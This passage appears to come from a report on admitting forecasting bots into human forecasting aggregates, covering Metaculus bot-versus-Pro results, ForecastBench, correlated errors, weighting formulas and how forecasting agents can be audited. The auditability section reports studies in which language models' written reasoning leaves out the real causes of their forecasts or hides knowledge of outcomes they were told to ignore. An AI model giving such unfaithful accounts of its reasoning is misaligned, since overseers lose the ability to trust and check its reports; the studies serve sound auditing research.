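| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Careful GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Biased GPT-4 Turbo | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Excluding the Bitcoin question, the biased assistant made individuals about 30% more accurate but nearly doubled the error of the median forecast. Advice can have both effects when it replaces many separate errors with one shared error. Suppose 100 people make unbiased forecasts with independent errors of about 30 units. Their average will typically be wrong by about 3. If a program halves each person's independent error to 15 but also raises every forecast by 10 units, the typical individual error falls from 30 to 18, while the error of the average rises to about 10.

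The biased assistant's advice could have caused such a shared error. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked it directly for the six quantities, all its answers were too high, by 13% to 471%. *Operational Collective Intelligence of Humans and Machines* (Gurney, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar pattern in a study of company earnings estimates. People who saw public information made better individual estimates but gave too little weight to their own private information, which made the crowd's estimate worse.

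The evidence from the assistant trial is still weak. With all six questions included, the biased assistant appears to have made the median more accurate, so the conclusion depends on leaving out one question after seeing the results. The method description also does not make entirely clear whether the table's medians are the errors of each group's median forecast or the medians of individual errors. Schoenegger and colleagues reported no clear evidence of an effect on the crowd in either direction.

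The trial also did not test direct entry, because it had no aggregate that combined unaided people's forecasts with the model's own. The control group used a weaker assistant that did not give forecasts, so the trial measured the benefit of a better assistant that did. Its results don't show how much of any benefit came from the model's numbers and how much came from thinking through the question in conversation. This matters because only the numbers could be entered directly into an aggregate.

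### When the program is the judge

In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reversed the usual arrangement by giving the human forecast to programs and letting them decide how much to use it. They asked GPT-4 and Claude 2 to forecast 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and had 925 human participants. They then told the programs the human median and asked them to revise their answers if appropriate. The instructions warned that crowds are hard to beat but sometimes wrong.

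| Model | Brier score before | After seeing the human median | Plain average with the human median |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Claude 2 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Giving the models the human median improved their accuracy by 17% to 28%. The models made larger revisions when their original forecasts were further from that median, with correlations of nearly 0.9. But averaging each model's original forecast with the human median was more accurate than using the model's revised forecast.

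This result supports the claim that a fixed rule can combine forecasts better than a judge who decides case by case. It is only indirect evidence about people, because a language model may revise its forecast too readily or too reluctantly in ways that a person would not. It also doesn't show that people would do worse than an average after seeing a program's forecast.

The difference from the plain average was only about 0.01. It was statistically significant, but the test appears to have counted three runs of each model on each question as 93 separate results. Runs on the same question share an outcome and a human median, so they provide less independent evidence than 93 separate results would. Schoenegger and colleagues also made this comparison after their planned analyses, so it needs repeating on other questions.

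These scores are out of date, because GPT-4 and Claude 2 had no web search in this test and today's best bots are far more accurate. A better model might judge more skilfully how much to trust the crowd. But if it is much more accurate than the crowd, a plain average may give the human median too much weight, so averaging, which scored best in 2024, might no longer do so.

### Evidence from newer models

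If programs become much better than people, passing their forecasts through people may do more harm than good. In their report on the assistant trial, Schoenegger and colleagues compare this with chess, where humans were stronger than computers until about 1994, could still make an important difference as partners for the next ten years, and then fell well behind. They suggest that the benefit they found from working with a language model could also be temporary.

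For the pilot study *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) recruited students and other adults in Berkeley, California, for teams of three, and analysed the results of 77 people. Each team forecast 10 of 30 Polymarket questions that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026, and every member entered their own forecast. Some teams worked without a language model, and others could use one of four, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro.

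The models working alone were much more accurate than unaided participants, with an average Brier score of 0.055 compared with 0.147. Ming afterwards divided the people who could use a model into very different groups based on how they had worked.

| How people used the model | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| Used it to check an answer they already had | 9 | 0.317 |
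| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 0.038 |

The 42 people who had a model averaged about 0.136, only slightly better than people without one and far worse than the models alone. Those who used a model to check their own guesses would have done better by answering 50% to every question. Most of the models' accuracy was therefore lost when their forecasts passed through people.

On these figures, entering the models' forecasts directly would have kept more of their accuracy. If the people and the models answered similar questions, an equal average of an unaided person's forecast and a model's can't score worse than the mean of their two scores, about 0.101. That is better than the 0.136 of people working with a model, though it may still be worse than the 0.055 of the models alone.

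The best evidence for keeping people involved is that the nine people who reasoned with the model had an average that beat every model's. A platform would need to identify such people in advance. The nine scored higher than other model users on intellectual humility, curiosity and perspective-taking, the tendency to consider other people's points of view. Among everyone with a model, people who scored higher on perspective-taking tended to make smaller errors, though the correlation was modest (r = −0.32). General cognitive ability had almost no correlation with accuracy. Because the group had only nine people and there were several traits to compare, these links could easily be weaker in a larger study.

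The pilot is also hard to interpret. People who mostly adopted the model's answer had nearly twice the error of the models themselves, which would not happen if they had copied the same forecast. Differences in timing might explain part of this, because outcomes are easier to forecast as they get nearer. Ming plans to collect forecasts at a fixed time in a larger replication. Team members also worked together, so their scores are not independent.

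A separate group of 30 people used a model that asked questions but withheld answers. Those who would otherwise have adopted its answers scored 0.149, about the same as people with no model. For these people, the benefit of a model seems to have come from the number it gave, which an aggregator could have entered directly.

Ming places her results among conflicting findings on human–AI collaboration. She cites *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, as an example of research in which people with access to a capable model performed worse than the model alone. Outperforming people who work without a model is an easier test, and Ming's participants passed it only narrowly.

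Direct combination doesn't always beat the best model either. In a tournament that asked people and language models to predict the success of new ventures, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde's *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that no pairing of a human and a model beat the best model alone. Combining the best human with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a rank correlation of 0.67 with the actual results. The study combined finished forecasts, and Csaszar and colleagues note that people working with a model while making their predictions might do better. The study also picked the best model after the results were known, which a platform can't do when a question opens.

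*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes experiments by Abels and Lenaerts (2025) with groups of 2 to 16 responders. Groups containing both people and language models outperformed groups of either kind alone. Individual models were more accurate than individual people, but the people's answers were more varied.

Results from business forecasting also depend on the setting. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) describes a large retail field experiment that compared demand forecasts made with different levels of human involvement. Fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the forecast horizon was short. The same review describes a study in which combining expert judgment with AI predictions gave more accurate estimates of how long tasks would take.

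These findings can all be true because the right weight depends on how much better the program is and how much it disagrees with people. In the formula for the combined Brier score, the best weight for the program is

w = ½ + (B_h − B_r) / (2D²)

and anything below 0 or above 1 means using only one of the two. If the typical gap is 20 percentage points, two equally accurate forecasts should each get half the weight. If the program's Brier score is better by 0.02, its best weight is 75%. If it is better by 0.04 or more, the human forecast adds nothing on average and the best weight is 100%.

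When a program's forecasts are entered directly, an aggregator can adjust their weight as the program improves, provided enough questions have resolved to estimate that weight. If the forecasts are passed through people instead, thousands of people would each have to change how much they trust the program.

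## Accuracy when many programs are admitted: skill and shared errors

A platform that lets programs contribute to its aggregate will get more than one. In summer 2026, 274 bots forecast in Metaculus's tournament, and bots often run on the same few language models. Even if each bot forecast as well as a Pro, they might all be wrong about the same questions, and human forecasters can't easily outweigh that many bots making the same error.

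### Bots against the Pros

Metaculus compares a team of ten bots with a team of ten Pros using its head-to-head score. The score is 100 times the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave to the actual outcome, and a negative score means the Pros did better. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros, for example 65.5% when the Pros gave 80%.

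The first five results below come from Wilson (2026), *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, and the last comes from his summer report. The summer interval is an approximation based on his p-value of 0.935.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
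| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The Pros clearly won three of the first four comparisons. In both 2026 seasons, their lead was small enough to be due to chance. The summer score is the closest to zero, but it is less precise than the spring score. It is consistent with a six-point lead for either side, so it doesn't show that the teams are equally good.

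Metaculus guards against luck in choosing the bot team by ranking the bots on questions that the Pros don't answer. It takes the top ten and combines their forecasts on the shared questions. There were 99 shared questions in spring. The Pros had three days for each one and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots forecast during the last hour and a half of that period and couldn't see the Pros' forecasts.

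The Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the averages were close. The best individual Pros had a clearer lead. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Wilson found that in summer four Pros beat every bot and Pros held six of the top ten places.

A bot won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026. De Neufville reports that Preseen's bot had placed third in the spring Cup. These rankings are weaker evidence of skill than the comparison with the Pros, because that comparison uses only bots that had already done well on other questions.

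### ForecastBench and the market price

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model, and 0.081 for the superforecasters. It projected that models would match the superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

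AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters slightly earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from a company called Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means that a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise about 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16.

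Half of ForecastBench's questions are dataset questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute considers market questions a better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on dataset questions by May, and in July Cassi's system ranked above them on market questions.

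The superforecasters in this comparison made their forecasts in July 2024, and the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered other questions later. It acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it plans a new human round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but both objections are fair. Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's finding that Pros beat bots "by a large margin", which was true of the 2024 and 2025 results but not of those from 2026.

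A more important problem for anyone building an aggregate is that ForecastBench gives entrants a forecast with each market question, namely the market's price from ten days before their own forecasts are due. According to Good Judgment, the institute's earlier analysis found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was given.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price. None was reliably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the price. Each difference would be significant if tested alone, and Dominus argues that they should be judged that way because other people had singled out these two entries beforehand.

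ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without the market price. On its 0-to-100 scale, where always answering 50% scores 50, Dominus found a typical score of 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. Nearly all of these models' apparent skill on market questions therefore came from the price, although the more elaborate systems at the top of the leaderboard may differ. An aggregator that already has the price gains nothing from a program that repeats it.

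### What live tests add

In the Metaculus tournaments and ForecastBench, forecasters answer before anyone knows the outcome, so a model can't score well by remembering it.

Live tests also capture failures that a developer would otherwise fix and rerun. In the spring tournament, some bots missed questions because a service went down or because they returned badly formatted answers. One of Preseen's two bots scored as high on average as many of the Pros on the shared questions but answered only 71 of the 99. An aggregate that relied on it would have lacked its forecasts on the other 28.

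Only a live test can show how programs perform when events turn out differently from all their forecasts. If the models' shared training data includes an election's result, none of them makes an error on that election. Tests on old questions can therefore hide shared errors as well as individual ones.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok, which each forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 football World Cup. All four models followed the same steps of searching the web, giving probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and placing a virtual $100 bet. This design suits the study of shared errors because a researcher can compare the models' errors match by match without worrying that one model had a better prompt.

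Most live tests cover short periods. The spring tournament's questions all resolved between January and May 2026, so its results are weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for 2030.

### A hundred bots and ten people

Take n equally skilled forecasters whose errors average zero and have variance s², and let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors. The error of their average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. Its variance therefore comes from n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

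[ns² + n(n − 1)rs²] / n² = s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding forecasters shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but does not change r. With s² = 1, the variance of the average falls as follows.

| Forecasters | r = 0.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.70 |

With a correlation of 0.7, a hundred forecasters are only as good as 1.4 forecasters with independent errors.

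Now let ten people with r = 0.2 share an aggregate with a hundred bots with r = 0.7, and let the correlation between any person and any bot be 0.2. Every forecaster is equally skilled. If the bots as a group have weight w, the variance of the aggregate's error is

(1 − w)² × 0.28 + w² × 0.703 + 2w(1 − w) × 0.2

If all 110 forecasters have one vote each, w is 0.91 and the variance is about 0.62, more than double the 0.28 for the people alone. The variance is lowest, at 0.27, when w is about 0.14.

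With these numbers, giving every bot a vote makes the aggregate forecast much less accurate, while leaving them all out loses almost no accuracy. At their best weight, the hundred bots improve the forecast about as much as adding between one and two people, and a single bot with one vote would provide most of that benefit (0.273).

The case for admission is stronger if the bots are better than the people. If each bot's error variance is 0.5 and the correlations stay the same, the best weight for the bots as a group rises to 40% and the aggregate's error variance falls to 0.22. Weighting every forecaster equally still gives 0.32, which is worse than the people alone. A platform that uses equal weights could therefore admit bots that are individually much better than its users and end up with a less accurate aggregate.

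The correlations of 0.7 and 0.2 are assumptions. In SAGE, the correlation between the models' scores and the crowd's was 0.3. This is a rough guide to how much programs and people can differ, but those were time-series models, which don't use news.

### Accuracy compared with what a bot adds

The same reasoning gives a test for whether to add a single bot. If the existing aggregate's errors have a standard deviation of σ and the bot's have one of kσ, the bot should get positive weight whenever the correlation between their errors is below 1/k. A bot that is more accurate than the aggregate (k below 1) always meets this condition, while one whose errors are 25% larger meets it only if the correlation is below 0.8.

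Ranking bots by accuracy can therefore pick the wrong ones. Suppose the aggregate's forecasts are typically 10 percentage points away from the best possible forecast, which adds 0.01 to its Brier score. One bot copies the aggregate and adds random noise of 2 points, so its Brier score is only 0.0004 worse. Its best weight is zero, because it adds only noise. Another bot is typically 20 points off and scores 0.03 worse than the aggregate, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with the aggregate's. Its best weight is 14%, and including it at that weight removes about 9% of the aggregate's avoidable error.

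A leaderboard could easily put a program that only copies the market price far ahead. On ForecastBench's market questions, such a program would outrank most of the entries.

### Ten bots and 274 bots

Where the Pros gave the actual outcome 80%, the summer scores of Metaculus's ten selected bots (−0.26) and all 274 bots (−12.08) correspond to forecasts of 79.8% and about 71%. The spring results were similar. The top bot scored −4.51 alone, and teams of two to ten scored around −2. Larger teams did worse until the score levelled off at about 50 bots.

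Shared errors alone can't explain this decline. In the formula for equally skilled forecasters, the variance never rises as n grows, whatever the correlation, so at worst the extra bots make no difference. Weak bots alone can't easily explain it either, because even large errors mostly cancel in a group of 274 if they are independent.

The next table separates the two effects. Ten good bots have an error variance of 1, and the other 264 have a variance of either 1 or 2. Each bot has one vote.

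| Other 264 bots | Error correlation | Ten good bots | All 274 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good | 0 | 0.10 | 0.004 |
| Weaker | 0 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
| Equally good | 0.7 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Weaker | 0.7 | 0.73 | 1.37 |

The larger team does worse only when it includes weaker bots and the bots share errors. The weaker bots have a majority of the votes, and their errors don't cancel because they tend to be in the same direction.

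The table illustrates the mechanism but not the size of the effect, because Metaculus's teams used a median rather than a mean for yes-or-no questions. The weaker bots may also share a bias, such as overconfidence, which would harm accuracy just as a high correlation would. An analyst could find out how much of the 12-point drop comes from each cause by comparing random teams of 10 and 50 similarly skilled bots. If the larger teams did no worse, the drop would come from adding weaker bots.

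Wilson concludes that Metaculus should look for strong, complementary bots instead of adding more bots. He also points out that selecting by overall rank can exclude a bot that is excellent in one niche and poor elsewhere.

### How much language models' errors overlap

Bots may make the same mistakes because many share models and prompts. Wilson's survey of bot makers after the spring tournament found that the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model in their final forecasts, and nine used GPT-5.4. Metaculus's own 65 or so bots, over a third of the field, shared a single prompt. Eleven of them ran DeepSeek-R1 with different search services, so an aggregate giving each bot one vote would have counted that model eleven times.

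They also rely on the same sources. Most of Metaculus's bots get their news from one provider, AskNews, as did the winner of the spring tournament. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system did only as well as the market. The system's explanations listed market trackers among its main sources. Two bots that relied on such trackers would share the market's errors, even if they came from different companies.

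Dominus gives the closest thing to a measurement. Of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price, and nine had one above 0.99. If two sets of forecasts on the same questions each have a correlation of 0.95 with the same price, their correlation with each other must be at least 2 × 0.95² − 1, or about 0.8. But a high correlation between forecasts doesn't establish that they share errors, since two accurate forecasters will also agree with each other. Dominus also cautions that a forecast can resemble the price without being a copy of it.

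Calculating r from yes-or-no outcomes has the opposite problem of making nearly everyone's errors look shared. For example, if the best possible forecast on many questions is 70%, and two forecasters miss that figure by independent amounts of about 10 points, their errors measured against the eventual 0 or 1 have a correlation of 0.95. This is because both forecasts are too low whenever the event happens and too high whenever it doesn't. A high correlation of this kind isn't evidence that either forecaster is redundant.

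An aggregator can avoid both problems by measuring how much the forecasters disagree. If D² is the average squared gap between pairs of n forecasts, their mean has a better Brier score than the typical member by exactly

D² × (n − 1)/(2n)

For ten bots whose forecasts typically differ by 8 percentage points, the gain is 0.003. If they differ by 20 points, it is 0.018. The aggregator can calculate this gain before any question resolves, but needs outcomes to learn whether the bots were accurate.

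The spring tournament provides weak evidence that the best bots may share fewer errors than expected, given the models they have in common. On the shared questions, the ten Pros had an average peer score (accuracy relative to all the other entrants) of about 23, while the six members of the bot team that made the individual top 20 averaged about 18. The Pros therefore led by around 5 points as individuals but by only 1.25 as a team. Combining forecasts seems to have helped the bots more than the Pros.

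One possible reason is that the Pros could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which would have brought their forecasts closer together before Metaculus took the median. Both gaps have wide margins of error, and some bots skipped questions, so this evidence is only suggestive. Still, ten people in a shared comment thread may have more errors in common than ten bots built by strangers, so it isn't safe to assume that only people make independent errors.

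### Mixing model families

Combining repeated forecasts from the same model removes little of its error. Metaculus's own bots combine five forecasts from their model, which evens out random variation between runs. But if the model misunderstands the question, all five forecasts may share the mistake.

Using models from several companies should help more. Suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.9 between two runs of the same model and 0.6 between runs of different companies' models. With equal skill and s² = 1, the average of twelve runs of one model has an error variance of 0.91, while the average of three runs each of four companies' models has an error variance of 0.68. With these figures, no number of models can bring the variance below 0.6, because the errors of different companies' models are still correlated.

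Successful bot makers act on this idea. Hindustan Times reports that one trick behind the best systems is having models from different firms research parts of a question and debate the answer. Nostreambot, the top open-source bot in the spring tournament, finished 11th out of 173. It includes Grok in its ensemble because Grok's errors have a low correlation with the other models' errors. These results are consistent with a benefit from mixing models, but good bots differ from bad ones in many other ways, and neither example compares a mixed ensemble with an equally expensive one built on a single model.

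Unusual information may help as much as an unusual model. Mantic, a British company, gives its bot paywalled data, and Preseen is trying to score news pundits by their track records to decide which ones to take into account. If a paywalled dataset contains something missing from the public news, Mantic's bot can be right when every other bot is wrong, even if they all use the same language model.

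An aggregator also has to consider whether each bot already combines several models. If five bots each average the same four companies' models, each is better than a bot built on one model, but they are also more alike, so combining them adds little. The aggregate might do better with four simpler bots, each using a different company's model, even though each would rank lower on a leaderboard.

### People who consult the same models

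Bots are useful in the ten-person example because their correlation with people is low, but that correlation may be rising. Top forecasters already consult AI, and Good Judgment says it uses AI throughout its work, though it always keeps people involved in forecasts for clients.

Suppose each of the ten people in the earlier example moves their forecast 40% of the way towards that of one popular program. The program's error variance is also 1, and its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each person's original errors. Each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.62, so everyone has good reason to keep using the program. But the correlation between their errors rises from 0.2 to 0.53, and the error variance of their average forecast rises from 0.28 to 0.36.

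The best direct weight for the hundred bots is then zero if their errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the popular program's, because people have already moved too far toward the models' forecasts. If people had moved only 10% of the way, the best direct weight would be about 5%, compared with 14% when nobody consults a program. A weight that an aggregator calculated from old data can therefore become too high even if the bots don't change.

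It helps if people consult different programs. With the same 40% movement but a separate program for each person, and a correlation of 0.7 between programs, the variance of the average is 0.31 instead of 0.36. That is still worse than using no programs, although using them would be better if they were much more accurate than the people.

Human forecasters already shared sources of error before language models. Dominus notes that the superforecasters on ForecastBench also saw market prices, and that one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right. Language models extend the problem to more questions, because a chatbot will give a number for any question, while a market price exists only if someone has opened a market.

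The same process could affect the comparison between bots and Pros. If Pros rely on the models that power the bots, the two teams' scores will converge partly because their forecasts do. A tie would then be weaker evidence that bots can match people forecasting on their own, and combining the two teams' forecasts would improve accuracy less than combining forecasts from two equally accurate teams that disagreed.

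A platform could look for this by checking whether its users' forecasts on new questions have moved closer together since language models became good at forecasting. Convergence alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because forecasts also converge when everyone becomes more accurate. It would be worrying if individual scores improved while the human median's score stayed the same or got worse.

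## Auditability: what can be checked afterwards

A platform needs the right records to find out whether its bots copy the market price or its users copy the bots. Records can also reveal mistakes, such as the wrong market value for Nvidia in the reasoning that Godzin's bot posted.

Auditing a forecast means answering several separate questions. The table compares a time-series model such as ARIMA, a language-model agent that searches the web, and a person who looked at a program's forecast before entering her own.

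| Question | Time-series model | Language-model agent | Person who consulted a program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what made the forecast? | A known version of some code | A known model and code, if the operator recorded the versions | The account holder, with the program's part unknown unless she reports it |
| What did it read? | One data series, if someone saved it | Search results and web pages, if someone saved them | Whatever she remembers reading |
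| How did it reach the number? | By a calculation that anyone can follow | Partly unknown, because its written reasoning may leave out real causes | Partly unknown, for the same reason |
| Can someone repeat the run? | Yes, exactly | Approximately, with the same model and saved pages | No, because she can't forget what she has learned since |
| Can someone recompute the aggregate without it? | Yes, if it entered directly and nobody saw it | Yes, on the same conditions | Only by removing her whole forecast, including her own knowledge |

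Better record-keeping would improve the agent's column a great deal and the person's only a little.

### Repeating a run

A fixed statistical program does the same arithmetic every time. For example, an exponential smoothing model might give the latest price a weight of 0.3 and its own previous forecast a weight of 0.7. If the latest price is 110 and the previous forecast was 100, the new forecast is 103 whenever and wherever the model is run. Some statistical programs use random numbers, but saving the seed, the number that starts the random sequence, makes their results repeatable too. A scorable function is also repeatable if its output depends only on its inputs.

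The auditor also needs the data as they stood on the day of the forecast. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which in 2002 drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998–2001. Many databases no longer show the original figures, so a model rerun on those databases would get different inputs from the original run.

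Forecasts from language-model agents are harder to reproduce because the model's output is partly random. Suppose an agent's forecasts on one question vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a rerun that gives 66% against a recorded forecast of 60% is not suspicious. An auditor would learn more by running the agent 20 times. If those runs average 75%, the original forecast is three standard deviations away, and the gap probably has a cause other than chance.

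The model itself might have changed. Paleka, Goel and colleagues say that the vast majority of companies keep the weights of a released version fixed, but the instructions around the model can change. They cite a reported Claude system prompt (the standing instructions a chat product gives its model) that mentioned Donald Trump's January 2025 inauguration, although the model's stated knowledge cutoff was November 2024. An agent that requests a company's latest model instead of a named version can also switch models without a change to its code. An operator can avoid these problems by running a model with downloadable weights and keeping a copy.

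Search is often the hardest part to reproduce. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues wanted to test a forecasting system that Danny Halawi and colleagues had published in February 2024. By December they could not reproduce it, because Google had withdrawn features of the news service it used and they could not access the alternative. A search service that still works may rank pages differently or return pages that someone has since edited.

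### What a log needs to hold

A sufficient log for an agent would contain:

- the wording of the question, the time of the forecast and the name of the operator
- the code, the exact model version, its settings and every prompt
- each search query, with a saved copy of every page the agent received
- the output of each model run and calculation, and the rule that combined them
- the forecast as submitted, with a note of any change a person made

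The platform would also have to save the other forecasts in the aggregate at that moment and the weight it gave each one. Forecast hubs already collect some of the information about operators and methods in their metadata files.

Saving the pages an agent reads takes little storage. If an agent reads 100 pages per question, each with 10 kilobytes of text, the saved pages for a 297-question tournament take up about 300 megabytes. The bigger obstacles to auditing are that some pages come from paid news services and that operators may not want rivals to see their prompts.

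Operators can keep a log private and still show later that they haven't altered it. When the agent forecasts, its operator publishes a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the log. Editing even one character of the log would change the hash. After the question resolves, an auditor with access to the log recalculates the hash and checks it against the published one. A match proves that the log hasn't changed since the hash was published, but not that it was complete.

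Researchers often disclose much less than this. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers, which found that descriptions of the software around the models were missing. None of the eight papers on agents reported what the agents cost to run.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

If the pages an agent read were saved, an auditor can remove one article, rerun the agent and see how the forecast and the written reasoning change. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. In 23% of the cases where removing an article had a large effect, the forecast changed but the reasoning did not. The correlation between the size of the forecast change and the change in the reasoning was only 0.22.

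The reasoning was more informative when the researchers added fabricated evidence, and omitted the influence of that evidence in only 2.9% of cases. A reader of this model's explanations would therefore usually learn that a planted article had mattered, but could easily miss the influence of an ordinary one.

The team also had a larger version of the model answer before writing any reasoning. Its answers mostly matched those it gave after reasoning, and the reasoning improved accuracy only slightly. This suggests that much of the written reasoning justified an answer the model had already reached. An agent that searches and calculates in several stages may behave differently, since its later steps depend on what it finds in the earlier ones.

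Small classifiers trained on the model's internal activity tracked changes in its forecasts with a correlation of 0.57, better than the written reasoning did. They also predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. This kind of audit requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give outsiders.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal that it remembers the outcome. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models told to ignore what they know about an event with models that don't know about it. Models trained to reason at length had the largest gaps between the two conditions, even though their written reasoning showed the fewest signs of the knowledge they were told to ignore. The paper notes that an auditor can check a mathematical proof for errors, but forecasting has no single correct line of reasoning to check against.

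Tournament comments may be even less reliable than the reasoning in these experiments. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes research suggesting that a model's internal drafts may reflect its reasoning more faithfully than its visible output does. A bot's comment is visible output, and the bot may write it after choosing a forecast.

People can also be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. The study shows that a sincere explanation can leave out the real cause. Choosing stockings is very different from forecasting an election, though, so we can't infer from it how often forecasters misreport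 their reasons.

A program's explanation is easier to test than a person's. *Position* (2026) describes a method in which a researcher changes the factor given as decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. If an agent's explanation for a 70% forecast rests mainly on one poll, an auditor can rerun the agent without that poll. A human forecaster who has read the poll can only guess what she would have forecast without it.

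### Checking forecasts against each other

An auditor can also look for contradictions between a program's forecasts on related questions before any of the questions resolve. Suppose a program gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could make a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents by selling it a $1 contract on each party for 60 cents each.

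Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into an automated test with ten logical rules. The table shows four of the rules, with forecasts that break each one and the failure rate of o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, on questions from forecasting platforms.

| Rule | Forecasts that break it | o1-mini's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite must total 100% | Trump wins: 50%; someone else wins: 70% | 58% |
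| Two wordings of one question must get the same forecast | First wording: 50%; second wording: 60% | 56% |
| If A guarantees B, B must be at least as likely as A | A team wins the final: 30%; it reaches the final: 25% | 27% |
| The chance of A times the chance of B given A must equal the chance of both | A: 50%; B given A: 60%; both: 40% instead of 30% | 41% |

The test measures a contradiction by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the program through a logarithmic market scoring rule. For an event forecast at p and its opposite at q, this is

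−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by 10 points, but they give 0.057. This counts as a much worse contradiction because 1% and 11% are far apart in odds.

This kind of test is practical only with programs. The team ran most of its forecasters on 5,000 sets of related questions and asked each question separately so that no answer could influence the next. A person who has just given an event 50% will remember that when asked about its opposite.

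Violations of some consistency rules were a good guide to accuracy. For the rule about the chance of both A and B, larger violations went with worse Brier scores (correlations of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions written from news articles). The rule about an event and its opposite was much less useful, with correlations of 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered only a small number of forecasters, and better models may simply be both more accurate and more consistent. Its failure rates are also too old to describe today's bots.

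Passing the test doesn't show that a program is accurate, since one that answers 50% to everything never contradicts itself on opposites or rewordings. The team adjusted a model's forecasts to make them more consistent, but this did not reliably improve accuracy. The test is still useful for distant questions, where an auditor can't wait for outcomes. The team published 3,000 such checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

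### Testing on past questions

An auditor can also backtest a program by asking it about past events as if they had not yet happened. This takes hours instead of months, but it measures forecasting skill only if the program has had no access to the outcomes.

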